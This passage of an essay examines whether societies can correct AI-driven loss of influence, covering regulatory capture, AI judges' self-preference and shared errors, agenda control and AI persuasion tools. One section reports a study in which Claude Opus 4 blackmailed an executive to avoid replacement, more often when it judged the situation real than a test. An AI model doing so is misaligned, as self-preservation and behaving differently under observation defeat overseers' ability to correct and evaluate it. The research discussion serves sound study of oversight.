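A case involving the chipmaker Nvidia comes closer to regulatory capture. The US Commerce Department polices exports of advanced AI chips. Lau and colleagues summarise New York Times reporting that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and nobody has proved that the lawyers changed the outcome. Commerce added Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies on 23 November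 2026, after the newspaper's reports and criticism from Congress. If this was capture, journalists and legislators could still push back against it.

Audits carry a similar risk when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Plants there normally hired the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

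AI companies still use the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation and also runs a joint business group with it. Some evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would fund their own work. This would remove the payment, but Anthropic would still choose whom to admit. Legislators could copy the Gujarat reform for the audits that Illinois plans from 2028, probably at little cost compared with what these companies spend.

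### Did powers grow because harm became visible?

Only some of the new powers support the optimists' view that visible harm prompts a response. Legislators set the August 2026 start date for the AI Office's powers in 2024, two years before OpenAI's agents attacked anyone. The ban on sexual images, the promises of embedded evaluators, and the stricter version of the FRONTIER Act, which is still a proposal, did follow public alarm. But it was useful to have the European powers ready when the incidents happened, because a society that legislates early depends less on concern rising quickly later.

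Pessimists argue that regulators' formal powers grow while regulators depend more and more on the companies for information and expertise. The dependence is real, but much older than AI. American aviation officials had long let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification of its aircraft, including the 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in 2018 and 2019. This dependence supports the pessimists only if it deepens as AI spreads. The gap in pay and spending between regulators and AI companies makes that plausible, but between 2024 and 2026 outsiders gained access to AI companies and lost little of the access they already had.

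The subjects that governments chose to regulate are better evidence for the pessimists. Governments made new demands on companies in response to rogue agents and sexual images, but Europe postponed and Colorado weakened rules on AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or public support. A gradual loss of influence would be likely to show in those decisions. Exceptions include California's law on automated firing and a broad AI law that Connecticut's governor signed in 2026 over the industry's objections. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* also reports that governors of both parties want to keep their power to protect workers and consumers. Most of Europe's high-risk rules will now apply sixteen months later than planned, and employers and public offices can use that time to build their work around systems that nobody has yet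 been required to check.

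## When AI systems supply the evidence needed to correct AI

To correct an AI system in a bank or a benefits office, a regulator needs evidence of how the system treats people. AI can read complaints, write studies and grade decisions much faster than inspectors can, so more of that evidence is likely to come from AI. An official who wonders whether to trust AI could then have only AI systems as sources on the question.

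### Checking a newspaper against itself

Suppose a reader wants to know whether her newspaper is accurate. She checks a hundred of its reports against the newspaper's own archive and concludes that all hundred are true. This is epistemic circularity, which means using a source to establish its own reliability. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, distinguishes it from logical circularity, in which an argument's conclusion is also one of its premises. The reader's argument isn't logically circular, because the newspaper's reliability isn't one of her premises, but she has no reason to believe her hundred findings unless the newspaper is reliable.

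Alston was mainly interested in sources he called "basic", meaning that any otherwise good argument for their reliability has to draw on them. The senses are an example. To check whether someone really saw a goldfinch, you can look for yourself, ask a friend to look or examine a photograph, but each method requires somebody to use their eyes. A newspaper isn't basic, because readers can go to the council meetings it reports on or read the court judgments. As long as some people do this regularly, it does little harm if everyone else relies on the paper.

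AI isn't a basic source either, since people can still read the complaints themselves. But AI could become one in practice if people stopped reading them, just as a newspaper would if courts stopped publishing their judgments and nobody went to council meetings.

Alston thinks a circular argument can justify the belief that a source is reliable, if the source really is reliable. But the argument cannot rationally persuade someone who doubts the source, because she will doubt the premises too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes his later remark that a believer in crystal balls could defend them in the same way. Correction usually begins with someone doubting an AI system, and circular evidence cannot settle that doubt.

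### Summaries, forecasts and surveys

Suppose an AI system decides who gets a disability benefit, and a minister hears that it is turning down people who qualify. Her department has 50,000 complaints, so officials ask an AI model to summarise them. A model also drafts a study of what would happen if human caseworkers took over again. The department surveys claimants online, and some of the answers come from chatbots. Another model grades a sample of the system's decisions. An AI assistant then reduces all this to three options for the minister. Each step saves time but can introduce errors that the minister cannot see.

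Sam Rickman found one such error in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025). Rickman copied the records of 617 people receiving social care in England, swapped the person's gender in each copy, and had several models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma used words such as "disabled" and "unable" more often for men than for women with identical needs, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. A council that read only Gemma's summaries might give women less care, and its staff could not detect the mistake from any single summary.

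Studying a policy's likely effects partly means forecasting, and AI models tend to make similar errors when they forecast. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Part of this gap may come from the choice of questions, because the human range comes from earlier research and surprising events can make every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Even so, a minister who consulted all three models would learn only a little more than from consulting one.

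In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), Sean Westwood showed how easily AI can contaminate surveys. He built a program that answers online questionnaires as an invented person. It passed 99.8 percent of the checks that researchers use to catch careless or automated answers. He also calculated that 10 to 52 false responses would have been enough to change which candidate led in seven national polls before the 2024 American election. Those polls were close, and the experiment did not measure how many survey answers already come from AI.

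In the benefits example, suppose 400 of 1,000 real claimants report unfair treatment. Adding 250 chatbot answers that all report fair treatment would lower the share of complaints from 40 to 32 percent. An activist could also raise the share by using chatbots to invent complaints. Pew Research Center recruits its panel by writing to random addresses, which keeps out most invented people but cannot stop a real member from giving the questionnaire to a chatbot.

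### AI models as judges

Researchers increasingly have one AI model grade another's answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice in medicine. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba (Qwen) answered 620 questions that American doctors had asked about patient care. Each model then ranked all eight answers, with the model names hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models ranked it. All eight models showed this bias, which researchers call self-preference.

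*Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that simple comparisons can make quality look like bias, since a model might deserve a high rank for writing better answers. Ansari and colleagues avoided this by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. When they showed the judges which model had written each answer, the bias shrank by only about 0.09 places. The bias was about half as large in simulated doctor-patient conversations. But this measure compares the models only with one another, so it cannot show which ranking was medically right.

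*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) cites research suggesting that models favour their own text partly because they can recognise it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that using a judge from another company does not solve the problem. They had 9 models grade the written answers of 39 models to more than 8,000 exam questions. Judges gave higher scores to models whose answers and mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this reflected the models' accuracy, but after controlling for accuracy, they still found a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65.

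One Qwen model, for example, graded a smaller Qwen model as 71 percent correct and a Llama model as 67 percent correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which have known answers, the smaller Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model scored 51 percent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes how shared mistakes can distort one AI model's grading of another. A judge model marks a wrong answer as correct if it would make the same mistake, so it overrates models that are less accurate than it is. It also marks a better model's correct answers as wrong when it would get them wrong itself. This is a problem for any plan to have an older, trusted model check a more capable one, because the older model could mark the newer model's best work as wrong.

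### What a second checker adds

Suppose an AI checker misses 10 percent of the faults in the benefits system, and the department adds another that is equally good. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, of the faults. If they fail on the same cases, together they miss 10 percent, and the new checker adds nothing. Between these extremes,

share of faults that both miss = 0.01 + 0.09 × *r*

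where *r* is the correlation between their misses. The table shows what different checkers would add to the first one.

| Added checker | Faults that both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| AI with independent errors | 10 |
| AI with *r* = 0.2, typical of human forecasters | 28 |
| Person who misses half of all faults, independently of the AI | 50 |
| AI with *r* = 0.77, as in the forecasting study | 79 |
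| AI that fails on the same cases | 100 |

The correlation of 0.77 comes from forecasts, so it only approximates how often two checkers miss the same fault. But the table shows why independence matters, because the person is a far worse checker than either AI and still catches more of the faults the first AI missed than a second AI with similar errors does. Even someone who missed three quarters of the faults would bring the total missed down to 75. The person would have to decide before seeing the AI's verdict, because automation bias could make them miss the same faults. The calculation also ignores false alarms, which take time to investigate.

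Research on exam questions suggests that real models' errors are far from independent. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Picking among the wrong answers at random would have produced a match 33 percent of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. If that trend continues, each checker will miss fewer faults as models improve, but adding a second checker will help less.

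In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, whereas the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but somebody would have had to look up the law to find out which one, because the votes alone could not show it.

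Asking a model the same question repeatedly may not expose its errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers to difficult science questions, and that each model gave them consistently. The sample was only 46 questions, and not all the results were statistically significant. Multiple-choice tests may also exaggerate the problem, since one tempting wrong option can mislead both people and machines.

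Shared errors can also hide a mistake from the person it harms. Someone who suspects an employer rejected her unfairly can apply elsewhere, and interview offers from other employers would be some evidence that the first was wrong. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen AI model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 percent if the firms had ranked people independently and at random. Some of the applicants without interviews probably suited none of the jobs, but anyone the models wrongly rejected would have seen what looked like agreement among 20 employers.

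### Tests that models recognise

A grade is also misleading if the system behaves differently during the test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists this as a behaviour researchers have documented. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The model resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it wrote that this was a test. These statements may not have caused the difference, since the same features of a run could have affected both what the model wrote and what it did.

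*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from ordinary use. Given one example of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with about 92 percent for people. Newer models may do better. To make its tests more realistic, a regulator would need detailed records of how people use the system, which the company usually holds.

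### Two measurements from 2026

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads, which rose from almost nothing to about a quarter between February and August 2026. Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings behind the index. Few organisations publish anything comparable, so the index is useful to anyone who wants to know how much work AI has taken over.

Self-preference could make the figure too high if the models credit Claude with work that people led. A constant bias is unlikely to explain such a steep rise in six months, but the bias may have changed if Anthropic changed the models that do the rating. The outside evaluators Anthropic has begun to admit could resolve much of this uncertainty by rating a random sample of the same work themselves.

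METR had a different problem, because its tests became too easy. In May 2026 it estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. METR compares AI systems with skilled people, so this measurement had not relied on AI to evaluate AI. Keeping it that way will take a lot of human work. Having three people each complete twenty 100-hour tasks would take 6,000 hours, about three years of work for one person. An AI model could estimate within minutes how long people would need, but the standard for measuring AI would then depend partly on AI's own estimates.

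### The options that officials see

The minister in the benefits example makes the final decision, but an AI assistant has chosen her three options. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) call this agenda control in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They think it is one of three ways AI can reduce people's collective power to decide. The other two are people losing their places in decision-making and AI systems gaining places alongside them.

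Moon and Boudreaux build their model on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. They track "decisive coalitions", groups that can settle a question if their members agree. They propose measuring how this power is distributed, how small a decisive coalition can be, and who belongs to the smallest ones. In the model's end state, one minimal coalition decides everything.

Agenda control can determine the result even if everyone votes freely. Suppose three officials rank the options for the benefits office like this:

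| Official | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Human caseworkers | AI with human review | Full automation |
| B | AI with human review | Full automation | Human caseworkers |
| C | Full automation | Human caseworkers | AI with human review |

If they first vote between human caseworkers and AI with review, A and C choose the caseworkers. Full automation then wins the next vote, because B and C prefer it to caseworkers. If they instead vote first between AI with review and full automation, A and B choose review, which then loses to human caseworkers. An assistant that suggests the order of the votes can therefore decide the outcome. Most committees probably don't have preferences that form a circle like this, but leaving an option off the list works whatever people prefer.

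Human secretaries and civil servants have always had the power to leave options out. But they leave out different ones, and a union, a newspaper or a rival department may bring a missing option back. If all these people and organizations consult AI models with similar errors, they may all miss the same option.

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms, because options that AI excludes "are just not there anymore". He suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision AI handles. However, the override rate would not reveal excluded options, because people can't override a choice they never saw. A falling rate is also hard to interpret, since officials may be deferring more or the recommendations may have improved.

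Nobody has measured how often AI removes options that officials would have chosen. Boudreaux says researchers have had no way to assess how a new model affects human agency, and he and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to do so.

### Where independent checks still work

Several of these circles take little work to break, because checking evidence is often easier than producing it. Reading 50,000 complaints would take officials months, but reading a random 100 might take a day or two. If the AI summary left out a problem that appears in 5 percent of the complaints, the sample has a 99 percent chance of containing at least one example. For a problem in 1 percent of complaints, the chance is 63 percent, and the officials might need to read a few hundred. They also have to read the complaints themselves and recognise the problem.

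Tests with known answers can catch biases that reading a random sample would miss. Rickman could detect Gemma's bias because the two versions of each record differed only in gender, so the summaries should have described the same needs. Kim and colleagues similarly recommend calibrating AI judges by comparing their grades with correct answers for each model the judges assess. A department could also mix in test cases that it knows the system should approve, as long as the system cannot distinguish them from real ones.

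Comparing models from rival companies would help against self-preference, and Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families. Such a comparison would also have helped in Rickman's study, because Llama's summaries didn't have Gemma's bias. But two models that agree may share an error, so the comparison is more useful when they disagree, because an official then knows which cases to examine herself.

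Physical and administrative records are the best protection, because they can exist whether or not anyone asks an AI. Payroll records show whether young workers have lost jobs, cancer registers show which tumours doctors missed, and Hugging Face's own systems recorded that someone had broken in. These records can reveal harms that leave a trace, such as lost wages, refused benefits, injuries and deaths. They are independent of AI only as long as AI doesn't write them. If the system that refuses a benefit also records the reason, an auditor who counts the reasons is still relying on that system.

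### Few known answers about influence

Loss of influence is harder to test for because researchers seldom agree on how much influence a group had. Political scientists still dispute, for example, how much influence middle-income Americans had over the policies that Gilens and Page studied. Anyone using those cases to calibrate an AI judge of influence would first have to take a side in the dispute. No modern state has gone through advanced disempowerment either, so researchers have no confirmed case on which to test a warning sign.

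Influence also depends on what would have happened if people had wanted something else. A record can show that a government did what most voters preferred, but not whether it would have changed course if they had preferred the opposite. People could therefore lose much of their influence even if employment records were complete and election results were accurate.

Researchers could create a few test cases with known answers. They could give officials realistic files that contain a workable and popular option, have AI assistants prepare some of the shortlists and people prepare the rest, and compare how often the option reaches the person who decides. This would measure agenda control directly, but it would not show whether that person still has any reason to choose what the public wants.

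## Whether AI tools can restore lost influence

The technology that weakens voters, regulators and unions may also help them. A tenants' association that cannot afford a lawyer, an economist and a campaign manager can get part of their work from a chatbot for a few dollars a month. If such help improved fast enough, gains in skill and organisation might make up for some of the influence these groups lose when institutions need them less.

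Kulveit and colleagues share some of this hope. One remedy they propose is an AI delegate that would represent a person's interests faithfully and keep up with other parties' automated systems. A delegate might read every planning notice in a city, object to those that affect its owner and bargain with the developer's software.

They also want better forecasting, including conditional prediction markets. In such a market, people could bet on what unemployment will be in 2030 if parliament taxes automation, and separately on what it will be if parliament doesn't. A gap between the prices would suggest what effect the tax would have. But parliament might pass the tax only if unemployment was already rising, in which case the gap would be misleading.

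Another proposal is tools that help people cooperate and bargain collectively. Software could, for example, collect boycott pledges that take effect only once 100,000 people have signed, so nobody has to go first.

These are research directions that Kulveit and colleagues do not claim to have tested. They also doubt that making governments easier for citizens to influence is enough. They warn that a direct democracy might serve people worse in the long run because it would be more exposed to harmful cultural changes, which AI could cause.

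### Correcting what people believe

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether a chatbot could change firmly held beliefs. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for three rounds, or about eight minutes, while a control group talked with it about something else. In the original results, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group on a 100-point scale, and by 12.3 points more in a second study. In the first study, belief had not risen again two months later. People who trusted institutions and AI less changed their minds less.

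The exact figures are no longer reliable. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the participant screening rules were applied inconsistently in the paper and its published analysis. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses, and still reported a reduction of about 20 percent. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues obtained a similar result in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, but three of them had also run the original experiment, so this is not independent confirmation.

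The same method can also spread false beliefs. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) describes experiments in which several leading models, when allowed to lie, both raised and lowered belief in conspiracy theories. People rated the AI that misled them as more informative than the one that corrected them, and they trusted AI more afterward. Telling the model to give only accurate information sharply reduced the harm, and a later conversation could undo it. Whether such a tool makes voters more competent therefore depends heavily on its instructions, which voters may never see.

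People also have to discover problems before they can correct them, and AI can make some of that work feasible. The California news organisation CalMatters uses AI to help it search the state legislature's hearings, votes and donations. It analysed more than a million votes, which a small newsroom could hardly have checked by hand, and found that Democratic legislators vote "no" less than 1 percent of the time, because they often let a bill die by not voting. However, a reader who learns this still has to persuade a legislator to change.

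### What supervisors have caught

Tax and payment authorities have some of the clearest measured results from using AI. In a trial in nine French departments, the tax authority used AI to search aerial photographs for undeclared swimming pools. By August 2022 it had found more than 20,000, worth about €10 million in tax. The United States Treasury reported that machine learning helped it recover $1 billion from cheque fraud in the 2024 financial year, though it had no comparison group. Both cases suggest that an agency can use AI to find violations it would otherwise have missed.

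Neither tool targeted a powerful opponent. A pool owner cannot hide the pool from a camera, but a multinational company can hire its own experts, with their own AI, to rearrange its accounts.

An agency can also use its tools on people who are easy to check. Hadi Elzayn and colleagues, in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2025), estimated that the American tax authority audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although it selected returns without knowing anyone's race. The disparity arose partly because the authority looked for wrongly claimed credits meant for low earners. Elzayn and colleagues found that looking for the largest unpaid sums would not have produced it. Better detection can therefore increase a state's power over its poorer citizens while adding little to its power over the companies it has trouble controlling.

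### Helping people agree

AI may be able to improve coordination more than any other part of the capacity to correct. Google DeepMind researchers built a system called the Habermas Machine to help people with different opinions find common ground. Each participant writes down their view in private. A language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each participant would rank them. The system uses these predicted rankings to run a simulated election and shows participants the winning statements. They criticise the statement they like best, and the system revises it.

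That second model is a simple AI delegate, because it votes on a person's behalf. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay on the system, warns that the model may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain their views. They would have an equal vote in the simulated election, but the delegate might cast it wrongly.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI mediator with 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred its statements to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time. The human mediators were ordinary participants with some training and a cash incentive, so the result doesn't show that AI is better than professional mediators.

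Deliberation with the machine also brought group members closer to agreement. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side of a question, and this gap grew by about eight points. In one set of groups, the share of groups in unanimous agreement rose from 23 to 39 percent. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not converge.

The system then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, who met for an hour a week for three weeks. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, while views on Brexit did not change. No government had promised to act on the results. Each group had about five members and no one to check facts or give expert evidence, so the groups could have agreed on something false.

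Governments have used related tools for real decisions. In March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and brought together about 450 people online to discuss fraudulent advertisements in small groups moderated by software. In July, the parliament passed a law that, among other things, required online platforms to verify advertisers' identities. Audrey Tang, who was digital minister during the assembly, credits it with shaping the law. But this is an easier case than a dispute over automation, because the government already wanted to act and fraud has little public support.

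In early 2025, nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, took part in an online consultation on the area's next 25 years. They submitted about 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes on them through Pol.is, a program that groups people by how they vote and identifies points of agreement. An AI tool from Google summarised the results, which informed local planners but were not binding.

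Speed is the main advantage of these tools. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes an American consultation on allocating donated kidneys. The consultation produced a fairer system that doctors and patients praised, but it took 20 years. If disempowerment takes five to ten years, a three-week method is far more useful, even if its conclusions are somewhat worse.

### Two groups of gig workers

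Unions and similar groups have used software to find out what employers do not tell them. In 2020, workers for the American delivery company Shipt suspected that a new pay formula had cut their earnings. The researcher Dana Calacci built a tool that read screenshots of their pay and pooled the figures. About 40 percent of the workers who took part were earning less. Workers protested and got press coverage, but Shipt kept the formula.

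Calacci and colleagues describe a later project in *FairFare* (2025). An organisation of ride-hailing drivers in Colorado collected data on more than 76,000 trips from 45 drivers over 18 months, and used it to campaign for a law that passed in 2024. The law requires companies such as Uber to disclose more about what passengers pay and what drivers receive.

Both groups had good evidence and some organisation, but only the Colorado drivers had a legislature willing to force the companies to respond. Shipt could ignore its workers. Neither project needed a modern chatbot. A chatbot could make the same work cheaper, but it would not have given the Shipt workers the support of a legislature.

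### Persuasion by machine

Organised interests can use the same technology to persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. In the studies of political opinion, participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a person or an AI. The table shows how far each type of human persuader moved opinion, compared with a conversation on a neutral subject, and how much further AI moved it.

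| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters coached against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the issues. The researchers paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity.

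AI seems to win by supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters. Claims persuaded people whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to feel lied to.

Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders had no detectable effect. A single conversation would therefore do little to change an election months away, but a campaign could talk to people repeatedly, or just before they vote. The participants had also agreed to take part and did so for a median of 14 minutes. Most voters would probably not talk to a stranger's chatbot for that long.

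### Comments, emails and ballot measures

Officials often judge public opinion by how many people contact them, and that number was already easy to fake before generative AI. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on repealing net neutrality, the rules that bar internet providers from favouring some traffic. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the about 22 million comments were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced 8.5 million supporting repeal, and one college student submitted 7.7 million opposing it.

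Those comments were often easy to spot because they repeated the same text, but a language model can reword each one at almost no cost. For *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023), Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to American state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the rest. Legislators answered 17.3 percent of the students' emails and 15.4 percent of the model's, so most could not tell the difference or did not try. Once legislators learn that such emails may be fake, they may also ignore real ones, so a cheap tool for contacting officials could leave ordinary citizens with less influence than before.

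In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) considers a more powerful channel, the citizens' initiative, in which citizens collect signatures to put a law to a public vote. He regards initiatives as "safety valves" for democracy and expects AI to make them cheaper and more frequent by drafting laws, organising campaigns and tailoring messages. That would help citizens whose parliament ignored them. But he fears it would also weaken deliberation and the civic organisations that initiatives used to depend on.

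Altman illustrates the danger with a fictional European country in 2029. An AI system funded by undisclosed donors finds public anger about immigration, drafts a law for mass deportation and gathers the required signatures within days. Fake online personas, including mothers and retired soldiers, argue for the law, and it passes with 58 percent of the vote. The scenario shows why signatures might become less informative, though it is not evidence that such a campaign will happen. A petition with half a million names once suggested that thousands of volunteers cared enough to collect them, whereas an automated campaign might need only one rich donor.

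Altman prefers a future in which AI supports deliberation. He proposes watermarks on AI content, independent audits of algorithms, and AI platforms run in the public interest. Governments would have to adopt these protections before automated campaigns became strong enough to defeat them.

### When both sides improve

Suppose citizens and organised interests start with equal influence over a law. AI makes citizens three times as effective and organised interests ten times as effective:

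citizens' share of influence = 3 / (3 + 10) = 3/13, or about 23 percent

Citizens can do three times as much as before, but their share of influence has fallen from a half to under a quarter because others' capacity has grown even more. If they had started with only a fifth of the influence, they would end up with about 7 percent. A trial that shows a tool helping a union therefore doesn't by itself show that the union has gained on its employer.

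The same gap could change the outcome in the simple model of correction. In that model, a society that becomes concerned late and loses half its capacity can still correct the process at a later stage. If AI tripled the society's capacity but made the required push ten times as large, correction would never succeed.

The numbers 3 and 10 are invented, and the advantage could go the other way. A company with a hundred lawyers may gain less from an AI lawyer than a charity with none. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant helped inexperienced customer-service staff much more than the most experienced. Persuasion might follow the same pattern. Elite debaters moved opinion 3.6 points more than ordinary people did, and this lead would disappear if both handed the conversation to the same AI.

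Even with equal skill, a campaign with ten times its opponent's money can hold far more conversations, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure varies much more than persuasiveness does. Organised interests can also pay for better models, private data and staff to use the results. Citizens are most likely to gain on tasks they couldn't do before and where more spending by the other side adds little, such as understanding a rejected benefit claim. They are least likely to gain in a contest for attention, where more money keeps buying more of it.

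Nobody has measured how much more AI helps one side than the other in an actual political dispute. That would require knowing how much AI improved each side's results, and lobbyists have little reason to reveal how much it improved theirs.

### Nothing to withhold

Even tools that favoured citizens might not be enough. They can make a group more competent and better coordinated, but a group that nobody needs still has nothing to withhold. In Mohseni's bargaining model, people keep their standard of living because AI depends on them or because they can inflict losses if bargaining fails. An AI delegate that negotiates brilliantly does not by itself change either condition. It could make things slightly worse, because the person it represents is no longer needed in the negotiation.

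Coordination can, however, let people use leverage they already have. Suppose a company has 10 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month. It will not notice losing one of them. If software helps a tenth of them leave together, the company loses $20 million a month and has a reason to negotiate. If the company earned nearly all its money from other automated companies, the software could organize the same boycott, but the lost revenue would hardly matter and the subscribers would have little to bargain with.

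Optimists can reply that votes, courts and ownership give people leverage that does not depend on their work. Pensioners have defended their incomes by voting, although they may rely on working people to make governments respect election results. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 works, to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The authors had no labour to withhold, since the company already had their books. They were paid because they owned the copyrights and a court was prepared to enforce them.

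The settlement paid the authors for the piracy but gave them no control over what the company did with legally acquired copies, because the judge had ruled that training AI on the books was lawful. AI could help more people find and bring such claims, but only where the law already gives them a right.

Ownership gives leverage mostly to people who own a lot, and the richest tenth of American households own roughly nine tenths of the shares held by households. AI delegates could study company proposals and vote small investors' shares as a block, which few of these investors would bother to do themselves. But even large shareholders may have little say. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta but controls about 60 percent of the votes, so AI delegates could not outvote him.

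Owning capital may also protect people less when the economy changes quickly, as the decline of the English aristocracy suggests. A household with a fixed number of shares could become richer every year while owning a shrinking fraction of the economy.

The optimists' reply therefore holds for now but would be weaker at an advanced stage of disempowerment. Votes, court orders and property rights depend on officials to act on them, and today many of those officials are people who could refuse an unlawful order. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over more of the drafting, interpretation and enforcement of law, which would remove some of that protection and make citizens dependent on AI to understand their own rights. People would gain most by using the new tools early, while they can still secure laws, contracts and ownership that would be hard to take back.

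### Who owns the tools

Much of this help would come from the companies that correcting agents may need to oppose. Google or its sister companies took part in the Habermas Machine, the Bowling Green consultation and the French search for swimming pools. That does not mean Google distorted any of them, and Tessler and colleagues found no sign that bias in their model explained how opinions moved. But a city that relies on such a system needs to be able to check it for bias each time the company changes it.

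Depending on an AI supplier would be most awkward in a dispute with that supplier. The New York Times, for example, is suing OpenAI over copyright. If its lawyers planned their strategy with ChatGPT, they would be sending it through their opponent's computers. A contract could forbid OpenAI to look, but the newspaper would have trouble confirming that OpenAI had complied.

Suppliers can also influence disputes they are not directly involved in. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company could decide which positions its models will argue for. Suppose a model wrote strong arguments for a data centre's supporters and weak ones for its opponents. The supplier would have helped the supporters, even though both sides had equal access to the model. Users might not notice, because each side would see only its own results.

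Komaitis argues in *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet* (2026) that this concentration is built into the technology. The early internet let anyone publish or build a service without permission, whereas the most powerful AI systems need proprietary data, specialised chips and experts that few organisations can afford. He puts the chance that AI will help democracy on balance at "effectively zero". This is far more certain than the evidence allows. He does not weigh uses such as Taiwan's assembly, and a few companies came to dominate the internet too, despite its open design.

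Komaitis makes an exception for open-source models and for AI that people can run and change on their own machines. A federation of unions could run such a model for its members without showing an AI company its plans, and could keep using it if the developer withheld the next version. The model might be weaker than the one the employer rents but still good enough to read a contract or compare pay records. A union would be at a greater disadvantage in a public campaign, where the quality of the other side's AI and the size of its budget matter more.
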